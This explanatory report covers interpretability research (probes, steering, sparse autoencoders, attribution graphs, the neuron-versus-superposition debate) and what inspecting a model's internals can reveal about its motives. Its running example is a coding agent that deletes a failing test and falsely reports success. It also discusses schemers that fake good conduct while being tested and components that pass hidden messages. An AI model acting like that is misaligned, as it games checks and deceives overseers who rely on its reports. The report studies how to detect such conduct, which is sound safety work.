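# How transparent neural networks can become, and what inspecting an AI system's motivations is good for

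## What do "black box", "grey box" and "transparent" mean for a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training rather than from rules a person wrote. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are neural networks. Their developers can read every number, but nobody can say what most of the numbers contribute to a given answer. Engineers call such a system a black box. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain what happens inside. One of their hopes is that people could find out what a model is aiming at by examining its internals, whereas today they mostly have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

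### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) describes the usual layout as an input layer, an output layer and one or more "hidden" layers in between. A network with more than one hidden layer counts as deep. In a language model, the input is text, which the program splits into short units and converts to lists of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from the old ones. It multiplies the incoming numbers by stored multipliers, adds up the products and puts the totals through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The last layer scores each possible next unit of text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

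The stored multipliers are called weights, and they stay the same between conversations unless somebody retrains the model. As the model runs, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations, which change with every word.

Training sets the weights. The program starts from random values, compares the network's output with the output it should have given, and nudges each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these adjustments an enormous number of times. People choose the layout, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights, but little else. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, the head of the AI company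 Anthropic, writes that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. He contrasts them with ordinary software such as a food-delivery app, which lets customers leave a tip because a programmer put that feature in.

Access to all of a neural network's numbers is not enough to understand it. Zednik (2019) gives two reasons in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The weights interact non-linearly, so the effect of any one of them depends on the others and on the input, and the things worth knowing about often do not correspond to individual weights. Individual neurons, the single positions in an activation, have the same problem, since many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several kinds of thing. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which nine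 plus five makes two. Its method was built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than on adding and carrying as a person would. The researchers had the weights all along but recognised the method only in retrospect.

By the same review's definition, people understand a network's decision-making to the extent that they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

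With that standard the three words can have fixed meanings. A black box is a system that people judge only by its inputs and outputs, because they understand nothing inside it or cannot get at the inside. A transparent model is one that people understand well enough to explain and predict its behaviour, including in situations where nobody has tested it. A grey box lies between: people can answer some questions about the causes of its behaviour and not others. (The phrase "white box" also circulates. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes it as another name for interpretability work that looks at internal mechanisms. It is a poor guide to how much anybody understands, since a researcher can examine every internal number of a model and remain baffled by it.)

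### Opaque to whom, and about what?

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if they do not know all the elements of it that matter for explaining it. Zednik adopts this definition and asks what different people need to know. In his example, a bank uses a machine-learning system to score loan applications. The teller has to know how to enter a date of birth, while a regulator has to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The engineer who must fix that association has to know which internal variables carry it. A printout of the weights would not help the teller or the regulator, and would help the engineer only a little.

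Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when the bank could find out why it refused an applicant but doesn't tell them, "standard" when the experts don't know the reasons either, and "deep" when even the experts could not find out, whatever effort they made. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through a chat window therefore face shallow opacity in addition to any opacity its developers face. How much of a large network is deeply opaque is an open question, and the amount may not be fixed. Zednik reads Humphreys as using "impossible to know" to mean impossible with the time, money and computing power available, so better tools can reduce deep opacity.

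Opacity also varies with the question. Suppose a model reads a French document and then falsely tells its user that it has checked the figures. To learn which language it was reading, researchers can collect thousands of sentences in known languages, find a pattern in the activations that tracks French, and confirm it on new sentences. To learn why it lied, they would need to know whether the model registered that no check had taken place, what it registered about the user's expectations, and which outcome the false statement served. The model is close to transparent on the first question and close to a black box on the second. So a model has no single level of transparency, and a grey box is more transparent on some questions than on others.

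*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's division of transparency into three kinds: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code realises it, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. A developer can read the code that runs a language model and record every activation in a run, but does not know the algorithm that the weights have come to implement.

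### Three things transparency could mean

The most widely used analysis of the word "transparent" is in the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). Lipton complained that researchers were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three senses of "transparent".

Simulatability is the strictest form of transparency. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Large language models fail this test because of their size. At one multiplication per second, a person would need nearly 32 years to process a single unit of text with a network that uses each of a billion weights once. Lipton notes that a linear formula with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, fails for the same reason. A compact neural network can be easier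 to simulate than either.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning people can understand, as when one branch of a medical decision tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Most interpretability research pursues this kind of transparency. But a part's obvious label can be misleading. In Lipton's example of a simple statistical model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

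Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton denied that deep learning has anything like this. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) seems to contradict him, since it calls the training of deep networks algorithmically transparent and only the trained networks opaque, but the two mostly differ in how they use the term. The training steps are understood well enough that students write them out as homework. However, nobody can prove in advance what those steps will produce, and this matters more for questions about motives.

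Lipton distinguishes all three senses of transparency from after-the-fact explanations, which may be useful without describing how the output came about. People explain themselves this way all the time, and he notes that human beings are transparent in none of the three senses. He warns that developers who tune such explanations to please their audience may end up with plausible falsehoods.

### Three routes to a more transparent system

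Carlsmith describes three broad ways we might get transparency from AI in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, part of a series of essays on the alignment problem.

Carlsmith uses the term "open agency" for a readable system built from unreadable parts. He compares it to a corporation, where nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider can follow the company's plans by reading their memos if those memos faithfully reflect what drives decisions. The main current version relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In Lipton's terms, such a system is decomposable at the level of its steps, though each step remains opaque. Carlsmith doubts whether the components' written records can be made faithful enough, and worries that the components could pass hidden messages or that one could go wrong on its own. A competitor that lets the components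 share an unreadable memory may also reach the same ability sooner and for less money.

Interpretability in the narrower sense means taking a trained network as it is and trying to make it less opaque. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess, or they can start from a human concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. Carlsmith objects that doing this exhaustively may be too hard in practice. His deeper objection is that very capable systems may use concepts people cannot grasp, and that some of what networks compute may have no short explanation. He still thinks interpretability is useful, and expects AI labour to speed it up.

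The remaining route is to replace machine learning with another paradigm, perhaps one closer to traditional software, which programmers understand because they wrote it. Carlsmith calls this by far the most speculative approach, because nothing else is nearly as powerful as machine learning. The switch he has in mind would happen before superintelligence, with AI systems doing much of the research, and would not help with the models that companies run today.

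### Reading and steering

Most work on the inside of a network combines reading, which is measuring something in the activations without changing them, and steering, which is changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

The simplest reading instrument is the linear probe. Researchers gather texts that have some property and texts that lack it, record the activation for each text at a chosen layer, and fit a small classifier that tells the two groups apart. The fitted probe is one line of arithmetic:

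score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of the same length that picks out a direction, and b is a constant that shifts the zero point. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For an activation with two entries, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries.

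A researcher can steer the network with this probe by removing the part of h that lies along w. That part is the score times w, which is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The new score is exactly zero because w has length one (0.36 + 0.64 = 1) and b is zero. Adding 3w to the original h instead would raise the score to 5.0. Both changes leave the part of h at right angles to w unchanged. The later layers then run on the altered activation, and the researcher compares the output with the original.

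A high probe score shows that information about the property is present at that layer, but the rest of the network may ignore it. Chalmers connects probes and interventions with two old ideas in philosophy about what makes an internal state represent something: the information it carries about what caused it, which probes test, and the use the system then makes of it, which interventions test. He discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether, say, a black tile lay on square e4. When the researchers altered the activation to match a white tile there, the network chose moves that suited a white tile, which is much better evidence that the activation represents the tile than the probe result alone. Amodei recalls a cruder demonstration, in which Anthropic amplified a model's internal pattern for the Golden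 Gate Bridge and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Steering can also mislead. It shows that a direction can change behaviour, but the network may never have normally relied on that direction. The change may also be narrower than its label suggests. Chalmers describes work that altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised flying to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower.

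Probes also require somebody to choose a question in advance and supply examples with known answers, which is a particular problem for studying motives. Examples of different languages are easy to get, but hardly anybody has reliable examples of a model saying something in order to mislead, unless they train a model to deceive on purpose. Methods that search for structure without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, don't require a question in advance, but a person or another model still has to work out what the structure means.

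### What counts as a motivation

Here, a motivation is a lasting internal cause that makes a model favour some outcomes over others across many situations. This definition applies whether or not models have feelings or are conscious. Chalmers similarly speaks of goals and world-models instead of the desires and beliefs we attribute to people. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of bringing the room to 70 degrees.

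The definition here requires an internal cause, but some philosophers would require only a pattern of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the view that having beliefs and desires means being disposed to act as if one had them. It also describes a related view, associated with Daniel Dennett, that it is enough for one's behaviour to be well predicted on the assumption that one has them. The definition here adds an internal cause because two models could behave alike in every test anyone has run and still act differently in a situation nobody has tried. Any difference between them before that situation arises would be internal.

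Transparency also requires more than knowing which concepts are active. As Chalmers observes, a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Representing that a war has broken out is also very different from having war as a goal.

People who inspect a model's motives may be looking for any of three things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair a program, but instead deletes the test that keeps failing and reports success.

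The investigators may want to know why the model took that one action. The reason lies in the network's state at the time, meaning its activations. It could be mundane, such as a misread instruction. To find it, they would replay the episode with one candidate cause altered. If the model deleted the test because it represented the test as faulty, removing that representation should stop the deletion, while removing comparable but irrelevant ones should not.

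Or they may want to know about a stable disposition, which has to reside in the weights, since activations do not last. A single episode cannot establish one, however well somebody explains it. The evidence would be the same internal cause operating across many episodes that vary in wording, task and stakes. Researchers can also tell a motive from a habit by changing what the model believes about the means to an outcome. This test follows from a principle Chalmers cites, that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Once a model believes that deleting tests no longer produces a passing grade, it will switch to whatever it believes does produce one if a passing grade is what it favours, but will go on deleting tests if it merely has a habit of doing so.

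The hardest thing to detect is an objective that the model hides from the people who examine it. Ordinary testing is weak here, and Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Good behaviour multiplies the odds that a model is hiding something by the probability of that behaviour if it is, divided by the probability if it is not. If a competent deceiver and an honest model would each pass a test 99% of the time, that ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. Carlsmith argues that behavioural study alone struggles to identify "schemers", AIs that fake good conduct as part of a strategy for gaining power, if they are good enough at faking it and know enough about their situation.

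Better evidence would come from cases where the two hypotheses predict different things. Investigators could alter the model's internal representation of being under test while holding everything else constant, and see whether its behavior changes in a way that serves the suspected objective. They could also look for signs that the model represents the truth while its output contradicts it. Such signs would also exclude the innocent explanation that the agent reported success because it had lost track of what it did.

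### Four grades of evidence

Claims about a model's motives differ a good deal in how much stands behind them. Four grades cover most of the cases.

| Grade | What somebody has to have done | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A lead worth following | Found an internal signal, or a piece of behaviour, that fits a hypothesis | Whether the signal has anything to do with the cause |
| A tested explanation | Altered the proposed cause, seen the predicted change in behaviour, and checked the obvious rivals | How often the same cause operates elsewhere |
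| A measured rate | Counted hits, misses and false alarms on a stated set of cases with known answers | Whether new cases resemble that set |
| Assurance of absence | Shown that the search would have found the motive, in any form that matters, had it been there | Very little |

A probe that activates while the model deletes the test is a lead. Replaying the episode with one cause removed gives a tested explanation of that deletion if the result matches the prediction. Measured rates might be the share of known deletions that a detector catches and the share of honest repairs that it wrongly flags.

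These grades don't strictly build on one another. A detector can have a well-measured rate even when nobody knows why it works, and investigators can explain a single incident thoroughly without learning how common such incidents are. Which grade is good enough depends on the use. A lead is enough to justify more investigation, but a company that wants to run an automatic alarm needs a rate.

Confidence that a motive is absent depends on how complete the search was, as well as on how accurate each measurement is. Even if fifty probes all read zero, the network could still have a motive for which nobody built a probe. Carlsmith thinks many of the methods that start from human concepts are poorly suited to giving high confidence that nothing important has been missed. The more mechanistic methods are meant to provide that confidence eventually, but he thinks they seem very far from doing so.

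## How much of a trained network can be broken into parts people understand?

A search for motives inside a network can only be as thorough as the list of parts being searched. Neurons are the obvious parts to list, because the network is already divided into them and anyone with the weights can count them. In the late 2010s, researchers examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by collecting the images that activated each one most. Some neurons had clear functions, such as detecting curves. But one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the researchers could not see what the two had in common.

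Language models seemed to be full of such polysemantic neurons. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests that web browsers send, and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the worry about such neurons to the neuroscience of the 1960s, and notes that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. If that held generally, neurons would be an arbitrary way to divide a network into parts.

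### Superposition

Most of the field came to accept the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network has to keep track of far more concepts than it has neurons, so training packs several concepts into the same neurons, and that this works because those concepts rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts.

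Each of the five concepts can be drawn as an arrow of length one on a graph whose axes are the activations of the two neurons. The arrows are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, in the order dog, apple, heart and two others. If only a dog is present, the reading is 1 along the dog arrow, cos 72° = 0.31 along the apple arrow and cos 144° = −0.81 along the heart arrow. A later layer that discards readings up to 0.31 therefore recovers only the dog.

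The packing fails when concepts appear together. The arrows for dog and heart add up to an arrow that points in the same direction as apple's. The reading along apple is 0.62, while the readings along dog and heart are each 0.19, so the later layer detects an apple that isn't there and misses both the dog and the heart. The scheme works only if dogs and hearts seldom appear together.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different claims. For example, two neurons could represent just two concepts, one as the sum of their activations and the other as the difference. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The cause of polysemanticity matters in practice because, if it is superposition, the concepts outnumber the neurons and researchers have to unmix the concepts before studying them.

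### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers built the sparse autoencoder to do the unmixing. It is a second, much simpler network that they train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a list of feature strengths, z. This list is usually much longer than h, but nearly all of its entries should be zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by multiplying each feature's direction in the activations by that feature's strength and adding up the results.

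z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose.

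Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder has three directions available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly either from (1, 0) at strength 1.2 plus (0, 1) at strength 1.6, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. Researchers hope that the shorter description matches the concept the network was using, but the loss has no term for meaning, so this isn't guaranteed. The penalty also distorts the strengths a little. Lowering the strength from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 of error but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so the autoencoder will settle on a strength that is slightly too low. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths instead.

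The first results were encouraging. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer with 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which scored the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons. According to Zvi's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Anthropic repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2024 with the same outcome, and found that more training compute lowered the error. The method also worked on images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders found curve detectors missing from the set known from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner pieces.

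Two findings complicate any claim to have identified all of a network's features. A larger autoencoder tends to split one feature into several finer ones, and Anthropic's researchers conceded that there may be no correct number of features to find, so there is no agreed total from which to calculate a percentage. Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks whose weights were still random, and found that the usual summary scores often did not distinguish features a network had learned from artefacts of the method. Some features from trained networks clearly do reflect learned computation, but a good average score isn't enough to show it.

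### Tracing one answer through the network

To explain what a network does, researchers need to know which features it has and how they interact. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features contributed to a single output and how they influenced one another.

A language model's layers contain two kinds of parts. Attention copies information from one word's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. The neurons that researchers count in language models are the units inside the MLPs.

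The researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to substitute for the MLPs. It predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs using a small number of active features. They then run a prompt and hold the attention pattern fixed as it was on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, so a feature active at strength 3 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Wherever the substitute departs from the real model, they add an error term to make up the difference. Finally, they delete the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by altering those features in the original model.

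In one of their examples, the researchers gave the model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that the model was already considering rhymes at the line break. The researchers had expected it to choose its words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The graph led from features for the sound of "grab it" to a feature for "rabbit", and from there to the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

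This is a tested explanation, the second grade of evidence described above. It concerns something quite close to a goal, because the model represented an outcome in advance and selected words to reach it. But the goal lasted for only one line of verse, so it is far from a motivation.

### How much the features and graphs leave out

Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The prompts were short, but a person still needed several hours to work out a graph for even a few dozen words. Without the error terms, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next word as the original model roughly half the time. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graphs also don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, which for some behaviours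 is most of what one would want to know.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the loss in terms of capability. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the model's real activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before, so this result doesn't mean that the features missed nine tenths of GPT-4. But the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild accounted for as much improvement as a tenfold increase in compute, and subtle abilities are presumably overrepresented in it.

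In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether the features were at least useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users typed. The team compared detectors built on sparse-autoencoder features with plain linear probes. The probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training examples. Detectors that used a handful of features did about as well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

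*The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, describes similar disappointments elsewhere. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Using features for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

The DeepMind result shows that splitting activations into nameable pieces throws away information that a probe can use. It doesn't show how useful features are for every task, because the team chose one that has the labelled examples probes need. Auditors have continued to use features when there are no such examples.

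The tools improved after that, partly because some researchers went back to studying neurons. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and researchers could change the answer by steering those neurons. This approach doesn't require training a second network, and it avoids the reconstruction error that such a network introduces.

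### Cammarata's case for the neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the idea of superposition famous, argued that it had been a mistake. His long, informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that a network's neurons are already its readable parts. He argues that researchers thought otherwise because their tools were poor and early networks were badly designed.

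He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. He had seen its grid of example images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing it might detect. He concluded that it was a V shape, because cats' faces and the fronts of those cars both taper to a point. Reinterpreting a grid of pictures after the fact is weak evidence, but the new label also predicts responses to other pictures that "cat or car" would not have predicted. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

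A prominent example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons unrelated to cars. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the circuit was ordinary generalization and composition. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit that seems to store a feature this way.

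InceptionV1's last layer had looked hopeless, with almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, whose flaws made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, and kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, he reports, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will fold unrelated things together. He found instead that its neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron stood for many kinds of car where a bigger network had several. (Whether larger models are therefore easier to read is a question for the end of this report.)

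Cammarata proposes recursive generalization to explain why so many neurons look as though they pack concepts arbitrarily, even if they don't. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, and each new trigger can lead to more. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see a connection at every step. The idea had appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper Cammarata co-wrote, before he could watch neurons develop over training.

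Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, they share it because the network has learned a similarity between them, so knowing one helps you guess the others. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes an example of this from the essay. A neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali, so Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they were "pr" words too.

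The danger is that a determined person can find a theme in anything. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, makes up a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests the common thread could be that Italy produces them all. The essay offers this as encouragement, but an ingenious reader could probably have found a thread in a random list of the same length. A proposed meaning is credible to the extent that it predicts new cases, as the V shape did. A fair test would apply the same procedure to random mixtures of neurons and see how often people find a plausible meaning for those too.

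Cammarata has also stopped thinking of neurons as nouns and now treats them more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which steps run next. On this view, one should ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Many of the neurons he has found track a feeling or a social cue, such as the righteousness of finding that the cheap version one bought works better than the expensive one. He expects "deception" to break down into smaller parts like these on close inspection, so he thinks it may be easier to map a whole network and then examine the relevant area than to search for a deception feature among unknown neurons. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the suggestion "highly speculative".

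### What the percentages count

Much of the excitement came from an estimate in Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model can activate positively or negatively, and each direction is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of these poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

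Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 MLP neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles in total. If the estimate holds for all of them, the counts are as follows.

| What the pole does | Share | In every 1,000 poles | In the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | 900 | about 2.95 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 70 | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2 to 4% | 20 to 40 | about 66,000 to 131,000 |

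Even the smallest row would leave a lot of room for something unpleasant. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles. If the exceptions fell at random, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figures are uncertain, because they depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The model's Donald Trump neuron also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around him, and its Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated jobs" appeared only because the auditing tool used just the preceding text, which hid the fact that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In small samples that he examined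 more closely, counting only strong activations, he found about 97% free of arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall number because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers not to rely on it too heavily.

As Zvi points out, the 90% figure is not directly comparable to the 1.7% that many readers set beside it. The 1.7% is from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that share of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. That is about 5,200 of the model's 307,200 neurons. The 90% comes from a different model and counts poles rather than neurons.

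Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so if his judgments are right, the whole network would have between about 203,000 and 227,000 such neurons.

But the two figures for GPT-2 XL measure different things. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. A neuron counted towards the 1.7% if the guesses matched its real activations with a score of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The 2026 figure counts neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron can easily meet this standard and fail the 2023 test, because "the Titanic" may be the right label for a neuron but poorly predict its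 response to the fourth word of a sentence about steam engines.

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, so none of the rise from 1.7% to 70% can come from the network becoming easier to understand. Better tools account for some of the rise and an easier test for the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. Researchers could do so by scoring the new descriptions with the old test.

### Do named parts add up to an explanation?

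Reactions to the essay split somewhat along professional lines. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science. Zvi quotes an observer who was puzzled that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called it fine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. That is a reason to discount the praise, though it has no bearing on whether the neurons are clean.

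The most prominent critic is Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about words. If a neuron has two or three grouped meanings, Cammarata would treat those meanings as related, while Nanda would call the neuron polysemantic, so they could report different percentages even if they agreed on every measurement.

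Nanda's other objection, which would hold even with a perfect score, is that knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't reveal what the neurons do together. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. An audit of single neurons examines no combinations, and the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs and more than 700 quadrillion groups of three.

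The coding agent in the previous section deleted a failing test and reported success. Investigators could label every neuron correctly and find that those for "failing test", "delete" and "task complete" were all active. But the same three would probably be active in an agent that removed an obsolete test at its user's request. The two cases differ in how the parts are connected, and so in whether the representation of a faulty test or the prospect of a passing grade led to the deletion.

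Cammarata's rereading of the car circuit suggests a reply to Nanda. A combination of neurons affects behaviour only if a later part of the network uses it as input. If that part is another neuron, investigators can examine it too, so they could follow the existing connections instead of searching trillions of pairs. Cammarata also argues that each explanation constrains its neighbours, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more of the network is explained. I find this a reasonable research plan but an incomplete reply, because the later part need not be a single neuron. Many neurons can each contribute a little to the same outcome, and attention, which controls what information reaches them, is not made of neurons.

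The objection matters most in the search for hidden motives. A model with 90% of its poles labelled is far better for finding leads than one with 2% of its neurons labelled, even allowing for the loose definition. But guaranteeing that a motive is absent also requires understanding the combinations, and Nanda doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee a complete picture.

### The companion paper and other tests

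On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical companion Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one in the audit, so its results do not check the 90% directly, but it replaces some of the essay's judgments with experiments.

To test how much of a neuron's activity matters, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's specialised neurons on each piece of text. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, though 2.9% is an average, and the error could have risen much more on rare inputs.

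They then grouped each neuron's strong firings by which earlier neurons drove them and which later parts of the network used the output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more influence than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare additional mode for tornadoes. This method partly answers Nanda's objection, because it defines a neuron's role by its connections as well as by the texts that activate it. The researchers concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

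Finally, the researchers had AI agents describe each neuron and tested how well the descriptions predicted its behaviour. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that fired the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and most passages in ordinary use will not fire a given neuron. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage and the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, the judge will flag about 51 of every thousand passages, and only about one of those flags will be correct.

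Their simulation test is harder and comes closest to the 2023 test. They disabled a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that could in principle be repaired, so the descriptions capture about three quarters of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments, which is difficult to do with a description that merely fits a list of examples.

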